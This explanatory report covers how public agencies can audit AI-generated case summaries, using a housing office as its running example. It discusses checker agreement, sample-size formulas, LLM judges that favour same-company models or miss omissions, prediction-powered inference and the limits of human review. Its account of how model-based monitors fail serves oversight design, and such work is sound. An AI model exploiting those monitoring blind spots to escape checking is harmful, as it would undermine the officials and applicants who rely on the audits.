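Checking a summary's statements against the file can't reveal what the summary leaves out, so a checker should read the file and write down the decisive facts before opening the summary.

The evidence for this order is indirect. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. They were no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and tended to adopt the suggestions. The models appeared more accurate when scored against these workers' labels than against labels from people working alone. An audit could overstate the housing module's accuracy in the same way. Many of the study's labels were a matter of opinion, so trained officials applying firm rules might be less suggestible.

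Reviewers can miss many omissions even when they have the source. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians reviewed AI summaries alongside the original records and found only 50.4 per cent of the omissions. GPT-5 compiled the list of omissions, so the clinicians may have considered some of them unimportant.

When software highlighted likely omissions, the clinicians found 60.3 per cent of the omissions themselves, a gain that could be due to chance. Including those the software had highlighted, 79 per cent came to their attention. But on long hospital records, the software had to highlight more than 60 per cent of the sentences to meet its safety target, so a reviewer would still have to do most of the reading.

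### Why two checkers?

Two checkers who each independently find half of the omissions will together find three-quarters of them (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). They may also disagree about what counts as an omission. Two doctors judged the 250 possible omissions that Lin and colleagues' software had found in 25 summaries. At least one doctor confirmed 141 of them, but both confirmed only 71. The doctors therefore agreed on 180 of the 250, or 72 per cent, which corresponds to a kappa between 0.43 and 0.47.

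Counting only the omissions that both checkers identified halves the average from 5.6 per summary to 2.8. An office should publish both figures, along with the kappa and the result after a third person has settled the disagreements. A single checker would have produced only one figure, with no indication of how much it depended on her judgment.

If the two checkers search separately, the overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many omissions both missed. Suppose the first finds 40 omissions, the second finds 36, and 24 are on both lists. The second checker found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 per cent. If she also found 60 per cent of all the omissions, there were 36 / 0.6 = 60. Together they found 52, so both missed about eight. The number missed is probably higher, because both checkers will tend to find the obvious omissions.

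### How many files are enough?

The answer depends on what the office wants to know. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects a share *p* of files, it needs *n* random files, where

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If the office checks at least 299 files and finds no case of a particular fault, it can be fairly confident that the fault affects fewer than 1 per cent of files.

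Estimating how common a fault is takes a few more. For a margin of error *d* at 95 per cent confidence,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the error rate is about 10 per cent and the office wants to estimate it to within 3 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, it needs to check about 385 files (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03²).

Comparing two groups takes many more. To distinguish error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of files in each group is

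n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To detect a difference between 10 and 15 per cent, the office needs about 680 files per group. With 1,000 applicants split evenly between two groups, it has only 500 in each, which gives a power of about 67 per cent. To increase the power, it would have to include files from earlier years. A finding of "no significant difference" between small groups is therefore weak evidence that the module treats them alike.

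These numbers hardly depend on how many files an agency handles, so an audit is a greater burden for small offices. At two hours a file, two checkers would need 1,540 hours to read 385 files, while one official could read all 1,000 in 2,000 hours. For an agency with a million files, the same audit would take less than 0.1% of the time needed to read them all. The housing office could cut the total to 970 hours by giving only 100 of the 385 files to a second checker. It could also share an audit with other offices that use the same module, although their scans and rules may differ.

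After launch, 385 checks a year come to about 32 a month. One month's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the office shouldn't read much into a small rise from May to June.

Testing an update takes fewer files if the office runs the old and new versions on the same ones, because it can then ignore differences in difficulty between files. Suppose the new version spoils 7 per cent of files and corrects 2 per cent, raising the error rate from 10 to 15 per cent. About 280 files would give 80 per cent power to detect that rise. The office should first run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update. If the policy has changed, officials also have to revise the reference answers before the test, or answers that correctly follow the new rules will be marked as errors.

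### Can another model do the checking?

A second model can check summaries far faster than an official can. *Artificial Authority* describes a test by Croxford and colleagues in which a model rated a summary of medical records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. Its scores agreed closely with theirs, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1 per cent of the time.

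Models seem to be worse at judging completeness than accuracy. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a model rated answers to questions about eye problems. Its agreement with a senior specialist had a kappa of 0.79 for accuracy and 0.44 for completeness. The specialist and a junior doctor also agreed less about completeness (0.57) than accuracy (0.66), so part of the difficulty is that people don't fully agree on what a complete answer contains.

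Good results on a test set may not carry over to real files. Fox and colleagues' best detector of omissions caught 37 per cent of flawed test notes and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of good ones. At the same setting, it flagged 44 per cent of real notes in which earlier reviewers had found no errors. Some of those notes probably did have gaps, but an office that expected 6 per cent would have far more flagged notes to check than it had planned for. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* argues more generally that a model judge is valid only if it agrees with experts under the conditions of its intended use.

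Model judges may also favour the module over the officials. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, models from three families all rated replies written by a GPT-4 tool above clinicians' drafts. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates models better than itself.

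Adding more judges helps less than the numbers suggest. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were not meaningfully better than the best single judge.

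A judge from a different company can still find errors that the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another company together found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the other company's model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Song also had to exclude some records whose origin was uncertain.

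### Correcting the machine's count

An office can use a biased model judge to estimate an error rate if experts check some of the same files. The method, *prediction-powered inference*, uses the experts' results to measure the judge's bias and then subtracts it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple version:

error rate ≈ (share of other files the judge flags) − (judge's rate − experts' rate, on the files that both checked)

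Suppose the judge reviews all 1,000 housing summaries and experts check 200 of them, chosen at random:

| | Experts found an error | Experts found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the summary | 16 | 10 |
| Judge cleared it | 4 | 170 |

The judge flags 13 per cent of these 200 and the experts flag 10 per cent, so the judge overcounts by 3 percentage points. It flags 112 of the other 800, or 14 per cent. The corrected estimate is 14 − 3 = 11 per cent.

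This method gives the right answer on average over repeated samples, but it may not be precise. In this example the margin of error is 4.4 points, compared with 4.2 points if the office had used only the 200 expert checks. The judge disagrees with the experts often enough to cancel the benefit of 800 extra files.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula that solves this with a weight, λ:

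error rate ≈ experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 800 − judge's rate on the 200)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the simple version. The best λ here is about 0.47, which gives an estimate of 10.5 per cent with a margin of 3.3 points. Without the judge, the office would have needed about 310 expert checks to get that margin. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this number of checks the effective sample size. Ideally, λ should come from an earlier audit, because the formula is sure to be unbiased only if λ is fixed in advance.

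The better the judge predicts the experts' verdicts, the fewer expert checks the office needs. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of checks falls by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in the experts' verdicts that the judge's verdicts explain. In the housing example R² is 0.44, but the saving is about 35 per cent because the office has only 800 other files. If a tenth of summaries had an omission, a judge with the 37 and 6 per cent rates from Fox and colleagues' test would have an R² of about 0.10. The office would still need about nine-tenths of the expert checks for omissions.

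The method also requires the 200 files to come from the same population as the rest, so experts can't check only the summaries that the judge flagged. They can check a larger share of flagged summaries than of cleared ones if they weight the results. Suppose the judge flags 140 summaries and clears 860. Experts check 100 from each group and find 60 faulty summaries among the flagged and two among the cleared. The estimated error rate is (140 × 0.60 + 860 × 0.02) / 1,000, or about 10 per cent. Without weighting, 62 errors in 200 checks would have given 31 per cent. The Home Office's 203 checks of asylum summaries may have the same problem.

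### What appeals and complaints miss

Appeals are a poor way to count errors, though they are cheaper than random checks. Suppose the housing office wrongly refuses 60 households. Half of them suspect a mistake, a fifth of those appeal, and half of the appeals succeed. The office would record only three of the 60 errors. The other 57 households may not have known that a summary existed or that it had left out a letter.

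Appeals are even less likely to reveal wrongful grants, because a household that gets a home by mistake has no reason to complain. These errors usually surface through fraud reports or later checks of people already receiving help. An agency that learns only from appeals will see mostly wrongful refusals, while one that learns only from checks on payments, like those behind the SNAP payment error rate, will see mostly wrongful grants. Either agency could adjust its module to fix the errors it sees and make the others worse, so a random sample has to include both refusals and approvals.

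Complaints are still useful for discovering new kinds of error. If an applicant complained that the module had confused her with her sister, that would justify checking other files for the same fault.

### What to keep on record

To find out why a decision went wrong, a reviewer has to reconstruct what happened at each step.

| Record | What it lets the reviewer do |
|---|---|
| Original documents and the text extracted from them | Tell a scanning error from a model error |
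| Passages the model received | Check whether page 41 ever reached it |
| Exact model version, settings, instructions and rulebook | Rerun the case and explain any difference |
| Output as the official saw it | See what was missing or highlighted |
| Pages the official opened, her edits, decision and reasons | Judge how far she relied on the summary |
| Later corrections and appeals | Connect the error to its consequences |

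The office has to save the model's output, because the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time someone appeals. It also has to keep these records for as long as people can appeal, which may be longer than the legal minimum. Since the records contain medical details and track how staff work, the office should restrict who can see them. Otherwise officials may open every page just to have it recorded.

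### Monitoring by capability

Many agencies will use one model for several jobs, so auditing each job separately will be expensive. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals instead monitor each capability, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts, across all the tasks that use it.

An older program trained to predict one disease in one group of patients gets worse as the patients change, so hospitals monitor each program for that decline. A general language model was never trained for the hospital's task or patients, so its problems are arguably more likely to come from its instructions, outdated knowledge or the way staff use it. The same problem can also affect several tasks at once.

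In one invented example, a hospital uses the same model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report information missing from each, but too rarely to reveal a pattern in any one task. When the hospital combines the reports, it sees that the errors occur once the input exceeds a certain length, so it can fix all three tasks by shortening the input.

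Suppose the usual error rate is 2 per cent and the housing office finds five errors in 100 application summaries. Chance alone would produce five or more errors about one time in 20. If the office also finds five errors in 100 complaint summaries and five in 100 inspection reports, it has 15 errors in 300 documents. Chance alone would produce 15 or more only about one time in 800.

But Kellogg and colleagues haven't tested their proposed framework or set the thresholds for raising an alarm. Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only one task. If the module omits physiotherapists' letters from its summaries of housing applications, hundreds of good complaint summaries will make the fault harder to detect in the pooled results. Kellogg and colleagues accept that every model needs an initial evaluation and that very high-risk uses still need their own monitoring. Those uses probably include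 decisions about housing, asylum or disability benefits.

They also suggest checking in two tiers, with automated judges screening outputs often and people reviewing the cases the judges flag. This would be risky on its own for omissions, because the judges could miss most of the flawed summaries and no reviewer would see those. Kellogg and colleagues call for regular human checks on the judges, and these should include a random sample of the summaries the judges cleared.

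One recommendation is to keep records in a standard format based on MedLog, a protocol for logging each use of AI in medicine. If several institutions recorded the same information, they could compare faults without sharing patients' data.

### Who should audit, and what should they publish?

The office's own staff know the rules best, but their managers may have staked their reputations on the module. The supplier knows the software but has an interest in a good result. An outside auditor has no stake in the module, but may not know what "good cause" means in practice and may be lenient with an agency that could hire it again.

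A reasonable compromise is for experienced officials to read the files while someone outside the office draws the sample, keeps the reference answers and has the right to publish the results. The officials shouldn't know whether a decision they are checking involved the module. Fox and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in evaluation, took a step in this direction by asking a clinician with no part in their study to grade the seriousness of errors without seeing their grades. The clinician gave the same grade for 9 of 12 findings and was one grade away on the other three.

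Outsiders need enough detail to interpret an audit's results. Fox and colleagues suggest four questions for any evaluation of an AI scribe: which kind of error it measured, what it used as the right answer, how many false alarms it produced, and whether the checking method is public. These questions apply equally well here. The checking method can affect the results as much as the product does. In one study they cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2 per cent of a set of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 per cent of the same notes.

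Agencies have good reasons to withhold some information. Case files are private, a published test set could end up in a model's training data, and a detailed account of how an agency detects planted text would help people evade detection. These reasons don't apply to error rates, sample sizes, the selection method or the level of disagreement between checkers. Agencies should publish those even when the results are embarrassing, and report wrongful refusals separately from wrongful grants.

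## What makes human review of a case effective?

In the audit example, officials noticed only 12 of the 36 errors serious enough to lead to a wrong decision. The housing office has to find out why they missed the other 24 if it wants to do better. One official may have had the summary but no access to the scanned letters, and another may have had only ten minutes to read the letters. A new recruit may not have known that stairs matter under the policy. Even officials who spot a problem may need a manager's signature to depart from the module's score, or fear a poor appraisal for holding up the queue.

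A review protects applicants only if the reviewer has the file, the time to read it, the competence to judge it and the authority to decide differently from the AI system without penalty. A commentary in FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, similarly argues that someone can satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule while lacking the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system.

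Someone also has to be responsible for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Indian ration shops that check customers against Aadhaar, the national identity database. When the system denied people food, no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal.

### How many errors does review remove?

The earlier formula for an official and a module working together also gives the share of decisions that are still wrong after review. If the module errs in 10 per cent of cases, and officials catch 40 per cent of those errors and overturn 3 per cent of correct outputs, the share is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 8.7 per cent. On 1,000 files, officials correct 40 errors and add 27, a net reduction of 13. If they spend two hours reading each file, review takes about 150 hours for each error in that net reduction.

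The result is sensitive to all three figures:

| What changes | Module alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 8.7% |
| Officials catch 20% of errors | 10% | 10.7% |
| Officials catch 80% of errors | 10% | 4.7% |
| Officials overturn 1% of correct outputs | 10% | 6.9% |
| Officials overturn 6% of correct outputs | 10% | 11.4% |
| Module errs in 5% of cases | 5% | 5.9% |
| Module errs in 20% of cases | 20% | 14.4% |

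With the original catch and overturn rates, review reduces errors only if the module is wrong in more than about 7 per cent of cases. If an office buys a better module, review by the same officials could therefore make the results worse.

Experience can greatly increase the catch rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 45.5 per cent of the time and inexperienced ones 19.8 per cent. In the housing example, those catch rates would give final error rates of about 8 and 11 per cent. The experiment may overstate how often radiologists accept wrong suggestions, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

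Telling officials to be more suspicious might not help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, like spotting a faint blip on a noisy radar screen. In the standard model, an official overrules the module when her doubts pass some cut-off. If she lowers the cut-off, she catches more errors but also overturns more correct outputs. Assuming that doubts follow a bell curve, lowering it enough to raise the catch rate from 40 to 60 per cent would also raise wrongful overturns from 3 to about 8.5 per cent. The final error rate would be 11.6 per cent, which is worse than with no review. To do better, officials need information that makes wrong outputs easier to tell from right ones.

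### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that laws should rely on human reviewers at all. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

Suppose a council won't let the housing office refuse families on the module's score alone, because the module makes too many mistakes. The office then requires an official to approve each refusal, and the council drops its objection. If the official catches few of the mistakes, families are wrongly refused almost as often as before, but the office now has permission to use the module. When someone discovers a wrongful refusal, the office and the supplier can blame the official who approved it.

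Green doesn't think requiring "meaningful" review solves this, because the word describes the review lawmakers want but doesn't show that people can do it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that software-generated explanations, a common remedy, don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Green would instead make the agency justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

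Reviewers sometimes catch errors. Green cites as an exception the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many mistaken risk scores. *For the record*, a review of AI-generated clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent.

In these cases, reviewers probably had something to compare the output with. Hotline staff speak to the caller, and a doctor who checks a dictated note may remember what she said. A housing official who has only the summary has nothing to compare it with.

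A randomised trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists is also mildly reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed if it had made a mistake.

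Other researchers accept that oversight often fails but think employers can design the job better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates noticing a warning sign from interpreting it, and failures at these two steps need different remedies. If an official never saw that the summary left out page 41, the screen needs to show the omission. If she saw the page but didn't think stairs mattered, she needs training. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes experts in the subject from people trained to detect AI failures. The housing office could have its officials review individual cases and a specialist look for faults across many cases.

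Green's alternative also depends on people, since a council could approve a bad module after reading a flattering report. But the council would at least have evidence from many files, whereas an official sees one file at a time and rarely learns whether she was right. An agency can also test Green's claim about reviewers. If its officials catch 80 per cent of the tool's errors and seldom overturn its correct outputs, their review is a real safeguard. Few agencies have such figures, so it seems reasonable to require them before an agency relies on review to justify a tool.

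### What different designs cost

The table compares several designs with having an official read only the one-page summary.

| Design | Extra time on 1,000 housing files | Can it reveal an omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | 167 hours, at ten minutes a file | No |
| Official records a view before seeing the output | 2,000 hours | Yes |
| Module abstains when unsure | Two hours for each file it passes on | Rarely |
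| Only an official can refuse | 1,400 hours for 700 refusals | Yes, in refused cases |
| Planted test errors | 100 hours for 50 files | No, but it measures how often officials notice one |
| Second reader | Up to 2,000 hours per reader | Only if a reader opens the file |
| Applicant checks the summary | Little reading, but a wait for replies | Yes |

Source links have the best experimental support. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with two possible answers after seeing a chatbot's response, which was wrong half the time. The study varied whether the response came with links, an explanation or both.

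| The response included | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Links made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, whereas explanations made them more likely to accept both. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked took 2.1 minutes, and those who didn't took 1.1. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, and the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the benefit for trained officials could be larger or smaller.

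The quality of the linked passage matters too. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), a study with eight users, participants often resorted to keyword search when the passage was missing or inadequate. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that a link doesn't show which statements are doubtful, so the reader still has to decide which ones to check.

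Software can also list facts that the summary leaves out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for lawyers who work with transcripts of sworn testimony. A model extracts key facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers, and marks each as present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer can click on a missing fact to open the passage. The housing official needs this kind of help with the physiotherapist's letter, but Farzi and colleagues haven't yet tested whether lawyers find more omissions with the prototype.

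An experiment with a similar tool suggests that showing people the gaps may not be enough. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited AI-written answers about scientific papers. The tool marks unsupported claims and shows claims from the papers that the answer omits. Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations, but they didn't change its text significantly more. They were short of time and found the screen cluttered.

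A short, specific list might work better. Fox and colleagues built a detector that checks clinical notes one fact at a time and identifies the missing fact when it flags an omission. It flagged about 25 per cent of notes with an omission and 2.7 per cent of complete notes. If 100 of the housing office's 1,000 summaries had an omission, a detector with those rates would flag about 49 summaries, half of them correctly. Officials could check all of these in a day or so, but the detector would miss the other 75 summaries with omissions.

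### Changing who looks, and when

Officials can read the file and record a view before they open the summary, as audit checkers do. Green cites research in which people benefited from making a preliminary decision first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people who saw a score anchored on it and decided no more accurately. But an official who records a view first saves no reading time, so the office may want to do this only for a random tenth of its files. That would take 200 hours, and the office would learn how often the summary changed a right decision into a wrong one.

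Another option is to let the module approve claims by itself but require an official to make every refusal. Suppose an unemployment agency has 700 eligible claimants and 300 ineligible ones. The module misjudges 10 per cent of each group, and officials have the same 40 and 3 per cent rates as before.

| | Officials review everything | Officials review only proposed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,000 | 340 |
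| Eligible people refused | 61 | 42 |
| Ineligible people paid | 26 | 38 |

Leaving approvals unreviewed reduces wrongful refusals here, because officials can no longer overturn correct approvals. But nobody catches the 30 wrongful approvals, and nearly all the gap-filling errors in the Korean insurance test were of this kind. Forged documents could also get through. The design is better suited to benefits that go to everyone who qualifies than to the housing office, where a wrongful approval takes a home from someone else.

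*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests matching the level of oversight to the stakes. A person would approve each case that exceeds a set value or involves vulnerable people, and other cases would get lighter monitoring. An agency that uses automatic approval could still have officials check the largest awards.

The office can test any of these designs by planting errors in the output for old files and counting how many of them officials catch. The test should also include correct outputs, so that the office can count how often officials wrongly overturn them. With 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to judge whether review is working, but not to rank individual officials. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a summary that leaves out the physiotherapist's letter.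 Managers shouldn't punish people for failing the test, or officials may start overturning good outputs to be safe.

Adding a second reader may not reduce errors. If two readers work independently and either can overturn the output, together they catch 64 per cent of errors but also overturn 5.9 per cent of correct outputs. The final error rate is 8.9 per cent, slightly higher than with one reader. If a third official with the same rates settles disagreements, the final error rate falls to 6.7 per cent, and she reviews only about one case in ten. But three people who read the same incomplete summary aren't independent, so at least one of them should read the file itself.

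Applicants know their own circumstances and can often spot an omission at once. The woman who can't climb stairs, for example, could notice that her summary doesn't mention it. The housing office could send each applicant the summary, ask "Is anything important missing or wrong?", and check the reply against the file. There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Applicants have no reason to point out mistakes in their favour, and those who struggle with written English may need an interpreter or a phone call.

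### When should the module pass a file to an official?

Abstention saves time if the module can identify the files most likely to be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that its answer is right, *E* the cost of a wrong decision and *R* the cost of a review. If officials still get a share *h* of the reviewed files wrong, the office should pass a file on when

(1 − p) × E > R + h × E, which means p < 1 − h − R/E

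Suppose a two-hour review costs £60 and a wrong decision costs £1,200, including the harm to the applicant. If officials never made mistakes, the threshold would be 1 − 60/1,200 = 0.95, and the office would review every file with a lower probability. If officials got 17 per cent of these files wrong, the threshold would drop to 0.78. The office should estimate the officials' error rate, *h*, from files that are difficult for the module, since they may be difficult for officials too.

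The confidence threshold for review should depend on how much harm an error would do. If a wrongful refusal costs £6,000 and a wrongful payment costs £600, and officials made no mistakes, the office should review refusals when the system's confidence is below 0.99 and approvals when it is below 0.90. By the same calculation, when wrongful refusals do enough harm, the office should review nearly all proposed refusals, which is close to the rule that only an official can refuse.

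The calculation works only if the module's stated confidence is well calibrated. Suppose its confidence is 0.96 for each of 500 files, just above the 0.95 threshold that applies when an error costs £1,200. The office expects 20 errors, costing £24,000, and accepts the answers because reviewing them all would cost £30,000. If only 80 per cent of the answers are right, there are 100 errors, costing £120,000. With an underconfident module, the office wastes money on unnecessary reviews. If the module's confidence is 0.90 but 99 per cent of its answers are right, the office spends £60 on each review to avoid an expected loss of £12.

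Using decided cases to adjust the module's confidence scores can make them accurate on average, but they may still be too high for particular kinds of file, such as those with translated letters. The scores are also a poor guide to omissions, since an answer may score very high even if retrieval never fetched page 41. The office can reduce this problem with simple rules, such as sending a reviewer any file that has an unreadable page or a medical letter the summary doesn't cite, whatever the score.

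### Time saved by not reading

As in the asylum service, a duty to read the whole file limits how much time a summary can save. If a supplier promises to halve the two hours that a housing file takes, the official can only achieve this by leaving about 30 pages unread, skimming, or saving the time on other tasks, such as by using the module to find documents or draft the decision letter. An office that counts unread pages as a saving should say so and decide which pages officials may skip. If someone then challenges a decision, the office can't rely on the official having read the whole file.

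Checking and editing also take time, though the evidence for this comes mostly from doctors. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

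At a health system in New York, 75 professionals used only 19.4 per cent of the replies that AI drafted for them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, apparently about the same study, puts the saving at around 20 seconds per reply. But the software drafted replies even to the 80 per cent of messages that nobody answered. If staff spent five seconds looking at each of those drafts, they would lose the 20 seconds they saved on the one message in five that they did answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload.

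Targets can leave officials no time to check the evidence. An official who has to decide ten cases a day has about 45 minutes for each, so if she reads all 60 pages of a file, she falls far behind colleagues who read the AI summary. She may rely on the summary most when the file is longest, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Managers who want officials to read the files have to set targets that allow time for it and judge teams on errors caught as well as cases closed.

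A backlog also creates pressure to lower the abstention threshold. If the module refers 200 files a month and officials can review only 150, the backlog will grow by 300 files in six months. The easiest way to clear it is to let the module decide more cases, even though a wrong decision does as much harm as before. The office should therefore work out how many reviewers it needs before it launches the module.

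Officials may also lose the skill they need for review, or never develop it. Green raises this concern about automation in general, and *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainee doctors who rely on models for answers may become worse at reasoning for themselves. Much of that warning rests on opinion pieces and surveys, so the risk is plausible but has not been measured. It could increase if the system abstains on difficult files, because recruits would see only those and not the ordinary ones that people usually learn on.

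High turnover would make the problem urgent. If 42 per cent of staff left each year, as in the asylum service, and everyone was equally likely to leave, only about a third of the original officials would remain after two years. Most of the team would then be replacements who had never done the job without the module. The housing office could have recruits decide complete files without the module before they start using it, then give all officials some unaided files each month. The random tenth of files on which officials record their own view first would provide this monthly practice.
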